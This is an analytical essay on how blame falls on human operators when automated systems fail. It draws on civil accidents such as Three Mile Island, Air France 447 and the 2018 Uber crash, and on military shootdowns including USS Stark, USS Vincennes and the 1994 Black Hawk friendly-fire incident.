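# Operators as Moral Crumple Zones: Who Is Blamed When Automated Weapons Fail

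## What a moral crumple zone is

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system they only partly controlled fails. The term comes from the study of civil accidents, but it clearly applies to war too. For decades armed forces have used weapons that find, track and identify targets by computer while people watch the screens. When such a weapon hits an airliner or a friendly jet, somebody has to decide how much responsibility belongs to the operators and how much to the people who designed, bought and deployed it. Here, "operators" means anyone who ran or supervised the system at the time, from a console crew member to the officer who authorized fire.

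The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the term from car design. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the moral and legal blame for a failure can fall on the operator, protecting the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". This can happen by accident or by intention, and she insists that she means more than scapegoating. A moral crumple zone can form without anyone choosing whom to blame, through how a system divides work between human and machine, how regulators certify it and how reporters describe the crash.

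### Autopilots and the "liability sponge"

The idea grew out of *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), a history of aviation law. It found that newspapers had presented automatic flight controls as a cure for the pilot's weaknesses almost from the start; a 1916 headline announced a device that "makes airships foolproof". In 1947 a US military aircraft flew from Newfoundland to England under the control of a punched-card program while most of the crew played cards and read. Legal responsibility did not move with the work to the people who designed the autopilots.

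Legal responsibility for a flight has mostly stayed with the pilot. A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, and courts have consistently upheld this. The pilot is responsible whether he uses the autopilot, misuses it or leaves it off, and even if he acts on false information from it. In *Klein v. United States*, a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court attributed the crash to the pilot, partly because he had not engaged the autopilot. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta*, the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally knocked the autopilot off because its switch had no guard. The court answered that the warning in the equipment manual served as the guard. Certification also relies on the pilot to handle failures. Regulators accept an autopilot if the pilot, having noticed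 a malfunction, has three seconds in cruise, or one second near the ground, to correct it and still fly safely. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies supporting those figures.

They call the person in this position a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the liability for actions that many people and machines shared. The cases vary more than the title of their paper suggests. The defendant was typically the airline, which has more money than its pilots, and in *Nelson v. American Airlines* a California appeals court made the airline prove that it could not have prevented an autopilot malfunction. Manufacturers also lost when physical evidence of a defect survived the crash, as in *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*. The liability sponge therefore seems to absorb whatever liability remains when nobody can prove a defect, and proving one got harder as electronics replaced mechanical parts.

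### Three accidents

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tried to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from a reactor. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to let off pressure, both as designed, but the valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out through it. The operators had many alarms but no direct reading of the amount of cooling water. As Elish tells it, they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Believing that the system held too much water, they switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

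Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". That summer a *Time* article, "Human error is to blame", covered a report by the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. The plant's operating company was more even-handed, and a film at its visitor centre attributed the accident to a combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures.

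Elish also counts the presidential inquiry among the sources of the human-error story, although she grants that it found systemic problems. She quotes its remark that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. Her reading is a little hard on the inquiry, because just before that remark, in *Attitudes and Practices*, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island explained that "people-related problems" included the whole system that manufactures, operates and regulates nuclear plants, as well as the shortcomings of individuals. Elsewhere the Commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident, but it listed poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room among the causes of that action, and judged that an accident like this one was "eventually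 inevitable". The inquiry spread the blame more widely than the headlines did.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. This left the pilots in control without the flight computer's usual protection against stalling (losing lift because the wings meet the air at too steep an angle). One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up. A recorded voice called out "STALL", a warning that every pilot learns to answer by pushing the nose down. Elish accepts that the crew should have had the knowledge and the time to do so.

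She also notes that the two control sticks gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing, and at one point one man was pushing while the other pulled. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automatic systems and had little practice flying by hand.

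The French investigators named several causes, including training and the feedback the instruments gave the crew. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN's report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about icing in these sensors and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

The pilots died in the crash, and the criminal case concerned Air France and Airbus. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, and a trial court acquitted both companies in 2023. On 21 May 2026, seventeen years after the crash, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them of corporate manslaughter, called them "solely and entirely responsible", and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash* reports that the court found the companies had been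 too slow to deal with known risks, including icing and inadequate pilot training. Both said they would appeal, and Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) announced that the company would go to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. If the verdict stands, it will have shifted the blame from the crew to the companies.

The 2018 Uber crash is the hardest case for the concept because the operator's lapse was so clear. On the night of 18 March, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel as the safety driver, responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

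The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over about the next four seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each switch discarded the record of her earlier positions, so the software could not detect that she was crossing. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber, concerned about false alarms, had programmed the system to wait one second before braking in an emergency and not to alert the driver during that second. The first warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also set up the car so that Volvo's own emergency braking was disabled whenever the experimental system was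 on. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

But the NTSB also found that Vasquez had streamed video on a phone for the whole trip, had spent 34 percent of the time in motion looking down, and had looked down for five of the last six seconds. The board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against inattention as contributing causes. Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and Vasquez had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

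Prosecutors acted only on the probable cause. Days after the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault. *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019) reports that a year later a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and asked the police to look further into the driver. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". The defence also maintained that she had been reading work messages, not watching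 television.

Elish gives one example in which people blamed the machine rather than its operators. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, to give massive overdoses in at least six cases, and the *New York Times* blamed the computer in its headline. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that crumple zones form most readily right after a well-publicized disaster. Her comparison also suggests that they form only when the operator had something to do with the outcome, since nobody could plausibly blame the technicians.

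### How an automated air defence works

Military operators nearly always have some part in the outcome. An air defence system, such as the US Army's Patriot missile battery or the Aegis system on US Navy ships, follows much the same steps whoever builds it. A radar sends out radio pulses and detects the echoes from an object. A computer joins successive echoes into a track, which gives the object's position, height, speed and heading. The system then sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. A missing reply does not prove that the aircraft is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or set to yesterday's code, or the aircraft may be a civilian one that carries no military codes. The computer or a crew member uses the IFF result, the flight path and any other information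 available to classify the track as friendly, unknown or hostile, and perhaps as an aircraft or a missile. The computer then ranks the threats and recommends which to engage and with what, and the final step is the decision to fire.

A weapon with a human in the loop does not fire until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop fires by itself unless a person stops it. Some systems can run either way, because a ballistic missile may leave too little time for approval. Vasquez was on the loop, because the car drove on unless she intervened. The difference matters less than it sounds, since in both arrangements the operator usually sees symbols on a screen and not the aircraft itself. An aircraft wrongly classified as hostile looks to the operator like any other hostile track.

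Automation bias and the rules of engagement shape what the operator then does. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and overlook evidence against it. The NTSB described a related problem, automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine properly, and cited research showing that the more rarely a system fails, the worse its operators are at catching the failure. The rules of engagement are the orders that set when and against what a unit may fire. They may require a radio warning first, or permission from a higher headquarters, or they may let a crew fire at once in self-defence. A crew can follow these rules exactly and still kill the wrong people if the track has the wrong label.

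Elish and Hwang doubted that people should be reassured by having a human in the loop. In *When your self-driving car crashes*, a Quartz essay for a general audience, they warned that designers have an incentive to give the human just enough control for a court to find the human at fault. They were writing about cars, and they offered no evidence that any company had done this deliberately. But a weapon that needs one button press from a crew with ten seconds to decide would fit the description well.

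### Blame that is partly deserved

A moral crumple zone is nearly the opposite of a responsibility gap, though the two are easy to confuse. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, because nobody had enough control over the machine or knew enough about what it would do. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) notes that these usual conditions for responsibility are harder to find in any one person when a system learns its behaviour from data and many people contributed to it. In a crumple zone, engineers, managers and commanders made choices that led to the harm and can be held responsible, but the wrong person is blamed or one person gets too much of the blame. The remedy is to look more closely at what each person did, rather than to write new rules about who is responsible for what, as a gap would require.

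The main objection to the idea is that the operator's error is often real. The Three Mile Island crew did turn off the pumps, the pilot did pull the nose up, and Vasquez was not watching the road. "Without a doubt", Elish writes, the plant operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse, but she objects that looking only at those actions hides the role of managers, designers and regulators. Her argument is about how blame is shared, so it holds even when the operator made a mistake. However, almost every accident involves decisions by managers and designers, so if any blamed operator of an automated system counts as a crumple zone, the term explains nothing. The definition must allow for some cases not to fit. The Uber crash fits only in part, since an attentive driver could probably have saved Herzberg's life, and the injustice, if there was one, is that Vasquez alone faced charges.

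Telling real fault from misplaced fault in a weapon failure takes answers to four questions.

1. What did the design and the organization make likely? Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, stress that accidents can happen when no component has failed, so a finding that the equipment worked as designed does not settle the matter. The design may be the trouble, or the training, or the decision to run the system with too few people.
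2. What could the operator know and do at the time? This means the actual display, the actual seconds available and the actual orders, without what investigators learned later. The answer bears directly on whether blame is fair, which depends on what the person could control and should have known.
3. Whom did officials and the press blame in public? First accounts matter here, because they often come before any investigation. Whether people in general lean towards blaming the human over the machine is a separate matter, which psychologists have tested in experiments.
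4. Whom did anyone formally punish? The public verdict and the legal one can part ways, as they did over Flight 447. In armed forces punishment runs from a letter of reprimand to prison, and an officer can also lose a command or a promotion without ever facing a charge.

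## USS Stark and USS Vincennes: blamed for holding fire and for firing

Within fourteen months, the crews of two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark held its fire while an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's two missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy reprimanded two of Stark's officers and punished nobody from Vincennes. The armed forces had revised their rules of engagement after the attack on Stark, and Vincennes' captain had that attack on his mind when he decided to fire.

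### Stark

Iraq and Iran had been at war for nearly seven years, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's investigation into Stark. Its report, which the US Navy (2018) released, gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the evening of 17 May.

Captain Glenn Brindel knew about the jet nearly an hour before the attack. He stopped in the combat information centre, where the crew tracks contacts and controls the weapons, and told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief to watch the jet closely because recent Iraqi flights had been going further south. Moncrief was the tactical action officer, who ran the room in the captain's absence. At 21:03, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send it a standard radio warning. Moncrief said "No, wait". Two minutes later the jet turned towards Stark, and nobody in the room noticed.

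At 21:07 the Iraqi pilot fired the first of two Exocet missiles. Moncrief saw the turn at about the same time and sent for the captain, whom nobody could find. At 21:08 an operator radioed two warnings, neither in the required wording. The first missile hit at 21:09 and the second less than half a minute later. Stark had not fired or turned to bring its weapons to bear.

The ship carried a Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, to defend against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, the Phalanx detects and shoots at missiles with a human on the loop, but it stayed in stand-by throughout the attack. The technician who operated it had gone to the toilet at 20:50, with a colleague's permission but without telling Moncrief. Nobody was staffing the weapons control position either. When Moncrief sent an ensign to take it over, the ensign found the ship's second-in-command sitting at the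 console and had to ask him to get up.

Some of the equipment was also in poor shape. The Phalanx had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for practice since March. The radar's automatic detection and tracking was not working. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, a May 1988 article, adds that the operator of the electronic warfare console had switched off the audible missile alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him. Even in automatic mode, the Phalanx might not have saved the ship, because the missiles came in near the edge of the arc it could cover.

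Nobody treated the jet as a threat because Iraq was practically an ally. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraq's air force had flown 330 missions of this kind in nine months, and American radar controllers called its jets "strike support general" rather than "hostile". A week after the attack, an opinion writer in the Los Angeles Times (1987) defended Brindel, arguing that Iraqi and Iranian planes had locked their radars onto American ships many times before and had always veered off when warned. The writer added that putting the ship's defences on automatic with so many friendly aircraft about would have been derelict.

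But the crew had also had plenty of warning. Staff officers had told them that a deliberate attack on an American ship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The day before, Brindel had attended a briefing on recent Iraqi attack flights. The rules of engagement, as the US Navy report quotes them, included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

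The Navy released Sharp's report with almost all of his opinions blanked out, but the U.S. Naval Institute quotes some of them. Sharp wrote that Brindel had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and that the anti-air readiness of the team in the combat information centre "had disintegrated". The board of inquiry recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief and a reprimand for the second-in-command, according to Stars and Stripes' *Kelso to decide Stark officers' fate* (1987). Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, held a disciplinary hearing instead of a trial and gave Brindel and Moncrief letters of reprimand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. Brindel asked to retire and Moncrief resigned.

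Stars and Stripes (1987) reported Brindel's complaint that the investigation "didn't go high enough". He had a point about its scope. When Admiral Carlisle Trost, the head of the Navy, forwarded the report, he wrote that its primary focus was "correctly on STARK itself" and that others were separately examining the larger questions about the chain of command. An inquiry focused on the ship was likely to find most of the fault on board.

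### Vincennes

After Stark, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, with more emphasis on the fact that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Vincennes arrived a year later with the Aegis system, whose radar and computers could track many aircraft at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The airliner was 27 minutes late, and its route to Dubai took it towards the ship.

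Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes and found that the two disagreed on almost every important point (Fogarty, 1988, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*).

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A code on the mode that civil aircraft use, for the whole flight | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
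| Altitude | A steady climb, to about 12,950 feet when the first missile left | A descent in the last half minute, with several people recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed shortly before firing | About 380 knots | 445 knots and increasing |

The false identification began with a small equipment flaw. The identification supervisor used a separate IFF unit that listened for replies from one chosen distance. He selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the listening distance did not move with the aircraft. Fogarty concluded that the unit had probably picked up the military code of an aircraft still on the ground at the airfield, because the weather was carrying radio signals unusually far. The supervisor announced a possible F-14. Aegis never attached the military code to the track, but another operator typed the label "F-14" onto the large screen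 in front of the captain, where the guess looked the same as other data.

The large screens could not show changes in altitude, so an officer had to read the figures on a small display at his own console to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Captain Will Rogers usually left this to his operators, who were better trained at it, and his own screen was set to the boats. He relied on his anti-air warfare officer, who testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people." That officer relied on the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who was calling out over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up.

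Fogarty could not fully explain the reports of a descent. One possibility was that the coordinator had read out the range, which really was falling, and others mistook it for the altitude. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a person under stress who is already sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator was certain that he was watching an F-14 on an attack run, which would descend. The figure of 7,800 feet that stayed with several of the crew was the altitude of the falling airliner 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

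Confusion over track numbers is another possible explanation. Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, which then changed to 4131. A few minutes later, 4474 belonged to a different aircraft 110 miles away. Later writers have argued that crew members who asked about the old number got the altitude of the wrong plane. That would explain a great deal, but Fogarty's findings do not establish it. The log shows one console operator calling up 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch. Fogarty ruled out the related possibility that two aircraft had shared a number on the data link.

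Aegis had the altitude and the civilian code right, but the crew of Vincennes misread the data, or did not read it, and believed one another instead. They did not simply over-trust their machine. Over-trust means relying on an automated system more than its reliability in the situation warrants, and under-trust means relying on it too little. Critics have described over-trust among crews trained to trust the Patriot missile system and among sailors who leaned too heavily on their ship's systems. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used Aegis as his only source of information. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that air defence operators are "unintentionally, set up to fail", and ask that they have the capacity to scrutinise a machine's output rather than over-trust it. The crew of Vincennes should instead have checked the shouted reports against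 the machine's figures.

Fogarty also found that Aegis "functioned as designed", but his recommendations suggest where the design fell short. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to look for a way to make the IFF unit follow the selected track. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went further, writing after he visited a mock-up that a commander needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. He also pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types.

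### Who took the blame for Flight 655

The first public account blamed the airliner. Crowe said that it had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported Fogarty's findings that the plane had been climbing, at a lower speed, inside the corridor.

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, agreed about the captain but not about the anti-air warfare officer, who could have checked the altitude with a quick look at his console. Crist gave the officer a non-punitive letter of censure. Crowe objected that such a letter was supposed to be private, which the publicity made impossible, and he did not think the officer culpable. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had the letter withdrawn. The Los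 Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified the officer as a Lieutenant Commander Lustig.

This stemmed from a disagreement between Crist and Crowe about what had caused the shooting. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft came from a military airfield, headed straight for the ship and did not answer warnings, and Rogers had very little time. If Crowe was right, better displays might not have saved the plane. But Rogers had already refused his anti-air warfare officer's request to fire at 20 miles, because no radar signals from the aircraft confirmed that it was a fighter. He was evidently still weighing the evidence, so Crist's view is more likely.

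Vincennes therefore fits only half of Elish's description. Officials protected the reputation of the technology, but the operators did not absorb the blame. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran and called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency and answer the challenges "significantly negligent". Fogarty had been gentler, finding that the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to that frequency, and that the Navy's warnings did not make clear which aircraft they meant.

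### When to fire

A case similar to Stark occurred in 2006. On 14 July, two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, a missile hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit off Beirut and killed four sailors. The ship's missile defences were not active. The navy had not expected Hezbollah to have an anti-ship missile, and activating the defences carried its own risk because Israeli aircraft were operating in the area. The navy later disciplined several officers, including the ship's captain.

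Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s partly from work on radar, describes the choice that all three crews faced. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching aircraft is hostile, *W* the cost of a wrong shot and *M* the cost of a missed threat, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*. Firing is the better choice only when

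*p* / (1 − *p*) > *W* / *M*

The crew should fire only when the odds that the track is hostile exceed the harm of a wrong shot divided by the harm of a missed threat. If a wrong shot is three times as bad as a missed threat, the odds must be better than three to one, which means a probability above 75 percent.

The following numbers are illustrative and come from no real system. Suppose that 100 attackers and 100 airliners approach a ship over the years, and that the evidence available to the crew sorts them like this:

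| Evidence of hostility | Attackers | Airliners | Odds that the track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 2 | 20 to 1 |
| Moderate | 40 | 10 | 4 to 1 |
| Weak | 20 | 88 | about 1 to 4 |

If a wrong shot is three times as bad as a missed threat, the crew should fire on strong or moderate evidence. They will shoot down 12 airliners and let 20 attackers through. If the navy decides after a disaster that a wrong shot is ten times as bad, the crew should fire only on strong evidence. They will then shoot down 2 airliners but let 60 attackers through. Some captain will have to answer for each of the 40 additional attacks, even if he followed the rule perfectly.

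The result also depends on how common attackers are. If only 10 attackers approached for every 100 airliners, all the odds in the table would fall tenfold. Even with strong evidence, the odds that an aircraft was an attacker would be only two to one, and a crew that considered shooting down an airliner three times as bad as failing to stop an attacker should never fire. The officers of Stark seem to have reasoned roughly this way, since hundreds of Iraqi missions had gone by without an attack on an American warship.

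On Vincennes, by contrast, recent experience suggested that an approaching aircraft was a threat. Of the 150 challenges that American ships in the Gulf had issued in the month before, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and the ship was already in a fight. An officer who started from the timetable, which had ten civilian flights leaving Bandar Abbas that day, would have thought it much more likely that the aircraft was civilian.

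Changing the threshold for firing reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better evidence reduces both, and some of it was already in the Vincennes's computer. Showing the correct altitude on the large screen would have made an airliner easier to recognise without making a real attacker harder to recognise.

### What a competent crew would have done

One objection is that neither crew faced a dilemma and both simply showed bad seamanship, skipping steps that a competent crew would have taken.

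For Stark the reply is mostly right. Three days before the attack, an Iraqi jet approached the destroyer USS Coontz. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the crew asked the pilot to identify himself at 39 miles, turned the ship broadside to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The jet never turned towards them, and they never had to decide whether to fire. The formula above leaves out such intermediate steps, which have little downside and either produce better evidence or deter an attacker. Stark's orders called for steps of this kind, and Moncrief rejected an operator's proposal to take the first, asking the pilot to identify himself. The captain also had control over the empty positions and the neglected gun. Brindel and Moncrief had superiors who set a cautious tone and escaped this inquiry, but the two men were not moral crumple zones in any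 strong sense.

The reply is weaker for Vincennes, whose crew did take the intermediate steps. They sent repeated warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies and aimed a fire-control radar at the aircraft. A fighter pilot can tell when a radar has locked on, but an airliner normally carries no equipment to detect it, so the lack of a reaction meant little. Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly.

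This case also has a comparison ship, the frigate USS Sides, which was 18 miles away. Its captain judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, noting that it would pass his ship at a distance, that it emitted no fighter radar and that F-14s had little ability to attack ships. At least two of his crew thought it was an airliner. On Vincennes, one officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial air, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. People with similar equipment could therefore judge the aircraft correctly, although the captain of Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

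Lustig did not check his console, although he had 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, and the check would have taken very little of that time. But Rogers had reorganised the watch for the Gulf so that Lustig advised him on air defence for both the whole group of ships and Vincennes itself, and also reported the air and surface battles to headquarters by radio. An inexperienced officer had taken over Lustig's old position, where someone with more experience might have caught the mistake. Fogarty concluded that the extra duties had made it harder for Lustig to assess the aircraft independently, and recommended that whoever held the post should no longer have to work the radio.

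## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, six years after Vincennes, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were patrolling the no-fly zone that the United States and its allies had set up after the 1991 Gulf War to protect the Kurds. Unlike the Vincennes crew, the pilots had looked at their targets before firing, but they mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds, a Russian-built helicopter. The dead included American, British, French and Turkish officers and several Kurdish representatives. It is the deadliest friendly-fire incident involving American military aircraft since the Cold War, according to TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare*.

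An AWACS, a radar aircraft carrying a team of controllers, was flying over Turkey to direct air traffic and identify unknown aircraft. Captain Jim Wang, the senior director, supervised the controllers. One handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled aircraft inside it. The AWACS also carried an officer called the airborne command element, who represented the operation's commanders and could call off an attack.

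### How the safeguards failed

An F-15 could query other aircraft in several IFF modes. Mode I used a general code for friendly flights, Mode II identified the individual aircraft, and Mode IV was encrypted, so a valid reply was strong evidence that the aircraft was friendly. The Mode I code was 42 over Turkey and 52 inside the zone, according to Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. The Black Hawks entered the zone still sending 42. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely did the same and that nobody had ever told them it was wrong.

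Captain Eric Wickson, the lead F-15 pilot, picked up a low, slow-moving contact on his radar and queried it. He got no Mode I reply. In Mode IV he got a friendly reply for about a second, then nothing for the next four or five seconds. He tried Mode IV again without success, and so did his wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May.

Nobody has established why Mode IV failed. Major General James Andrus, who led the Air Force's accident board, listed five possible causes in an opinion reproduced in the printed edition of GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*. The pilots may have chosen the wrong setting, their equipment may have mishandled the replies, the helicopters' codes may have been wrong, the two helicopters' replies may have garbled each other, or mountains may have blocked the signal. The Army's commander in Europe objected to the suggestion about the codes, since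 nothing in the board's evidence supported it.

Andrus was more definite about Mode I, and he was wrong. He attributed the missing reply to the helicopters' use of code 42. But on two of Wickson's attempts, as Wickson described them, his equipment should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. The AWACS was receiving such replies from the helicopters at the time. (Leveson and colleagues apply this finding to Mode IV, but GAO made it about Modes I and II.)

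The helicopter and fighter pilots could not talk to each other either. The Black Hawks were still on the radio frequency used for flying to the zone, while the F-15s had switched to the one used inside it. A shared frequency would not have been enough, because the F-15s used anti-jamming radios that the Black Hawks lacked. The fighter pilots could turn the anti-jamming mode off, and their orders told them to do so when talking to certain other types of aircraft, but not Black Hawks. The operation's commander testified that staff had presented the helicopters' separate frequency to him as a safety measure. Leveson and colleagues also cite testimony that helicopter pilots had complained six months earlier about fighters locking their radars onto them, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. The helicopter pilots got new radios only after the shootdown.

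The AWACS crew knew the Black Hawks were flying. When the helicopters took off from the border town of Zakhu for Irbil, deep inside the zone, their pilots radioed Lieutenant Joseph Halcli, the controller for aircraft heading to the zone. They gave their destination by its code name, Lima. Halcli did not know which city Lima was and did not look it up, and he thought the helicopters would stay near the boundary.

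When the Black Hawks flew into the mountains, their radar and IFF returns faded from the AWACS screens. The computer kept moving their symbol at its last known speed and heading, but without the letter H that marked it as a helicopter. A surveillance officer noticed the symbol and put an arrow on Wang's screen to get his attention. Wang did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds. The crew then removed the symbol. Wang later explained that they assumed the helicopters had landed and did not want to leave a wrong position on the screen, because commanders on the ground were watching the same picture live.

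Wickson reported his radar contact to the AWACS twice. The first time, a controller answered that he had nothing there. The second time, a controller confirmed a contact but did not suggest that it might be friendly. By then, the helicopters' IFF replies had begun to return. On the AWACS tape, the replies are intermittent from about seven minutes before the shootdown, become more frequent over three minutes, and then hold steady for two. The fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens to tell apart only in the last two minutes. The board found no evidence that anybody on the AWACS had recognised the replies.

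The crew had been badly prepared. It was their first day working together, and they had done only one of the two required simulator sessions. Their maps were outdated, and their list of friendly aircraft included no Black Hawks. Wang's superior, the mission crew commander, had flown only once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. Experienced instructors were on board, but one was taking a break in the galley and another had gone to the back to read and nap.

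The pilots therefore had to identify the helicopters by sight. Wickson told GAO that he had looked for "between 3 and 4 seconds". May, who was further away, looked for two or three. Andrus judged that they were unlikely to have seen the helicopters' markings at that speed, height and distance. The Black Hawks were carrying extra fuel tanks on the sides, where a Hind has wings with weapons. The pilots had trained on pictures that the Army took from the ground, which showed Black Hawks without those tanks.

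Wickson checked a book of silhouettes, decided that he had seen Hinds and asked May to confirm. May answered "Tally two". He later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters, but Wickson took the answer as confirmation. Wickson told the AWACS that they were attacking, tried Mode I one last time and fired. May shot down the other helicopter.

The officer serving as airborne command element heard the pilots talking about a visual identification and did not intervene. The operation's orders required pilots to report to him when they intercepted an unidentified aircraft, and he expected them to ask for guidance. He testified that their speed surprised him. They had no need to hurry. The mission director told GAO that the F-15s had time to fly back to Turkish airspace, refuel and still catch the helicopters before they left the zone. Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, who commanded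 the operation, suspected that the F-15 pilots rushed because of a rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had scored the operation's only previous shootdown. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s.

### Fourteen investigations and one trial

Andrus published his opinion six weeks after the shootdown. He described "a chain of events" that began with unclear guidance from the operation's headquarters and ended with Wickson's misidentification and May's failure to say that he could not confirm it. Andrus also found that Wickson had acted within the rules of engagement. According to Time, Pilkington later testified that the pilots had violated those rules.

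Two Air Force commands then considered charges against 14 officers. In the AWACS inquiry, the team took new testimony and flew on an AWACS. The inquiry officer ruled out negligent homicide because the pilots' misidentification was an independent act that the controllers could not have foreseen. He charged Wang, three other crew members and the airborne command element with dereliction of duty. After a hearing with 48 witnesses, only Wang went to trial.

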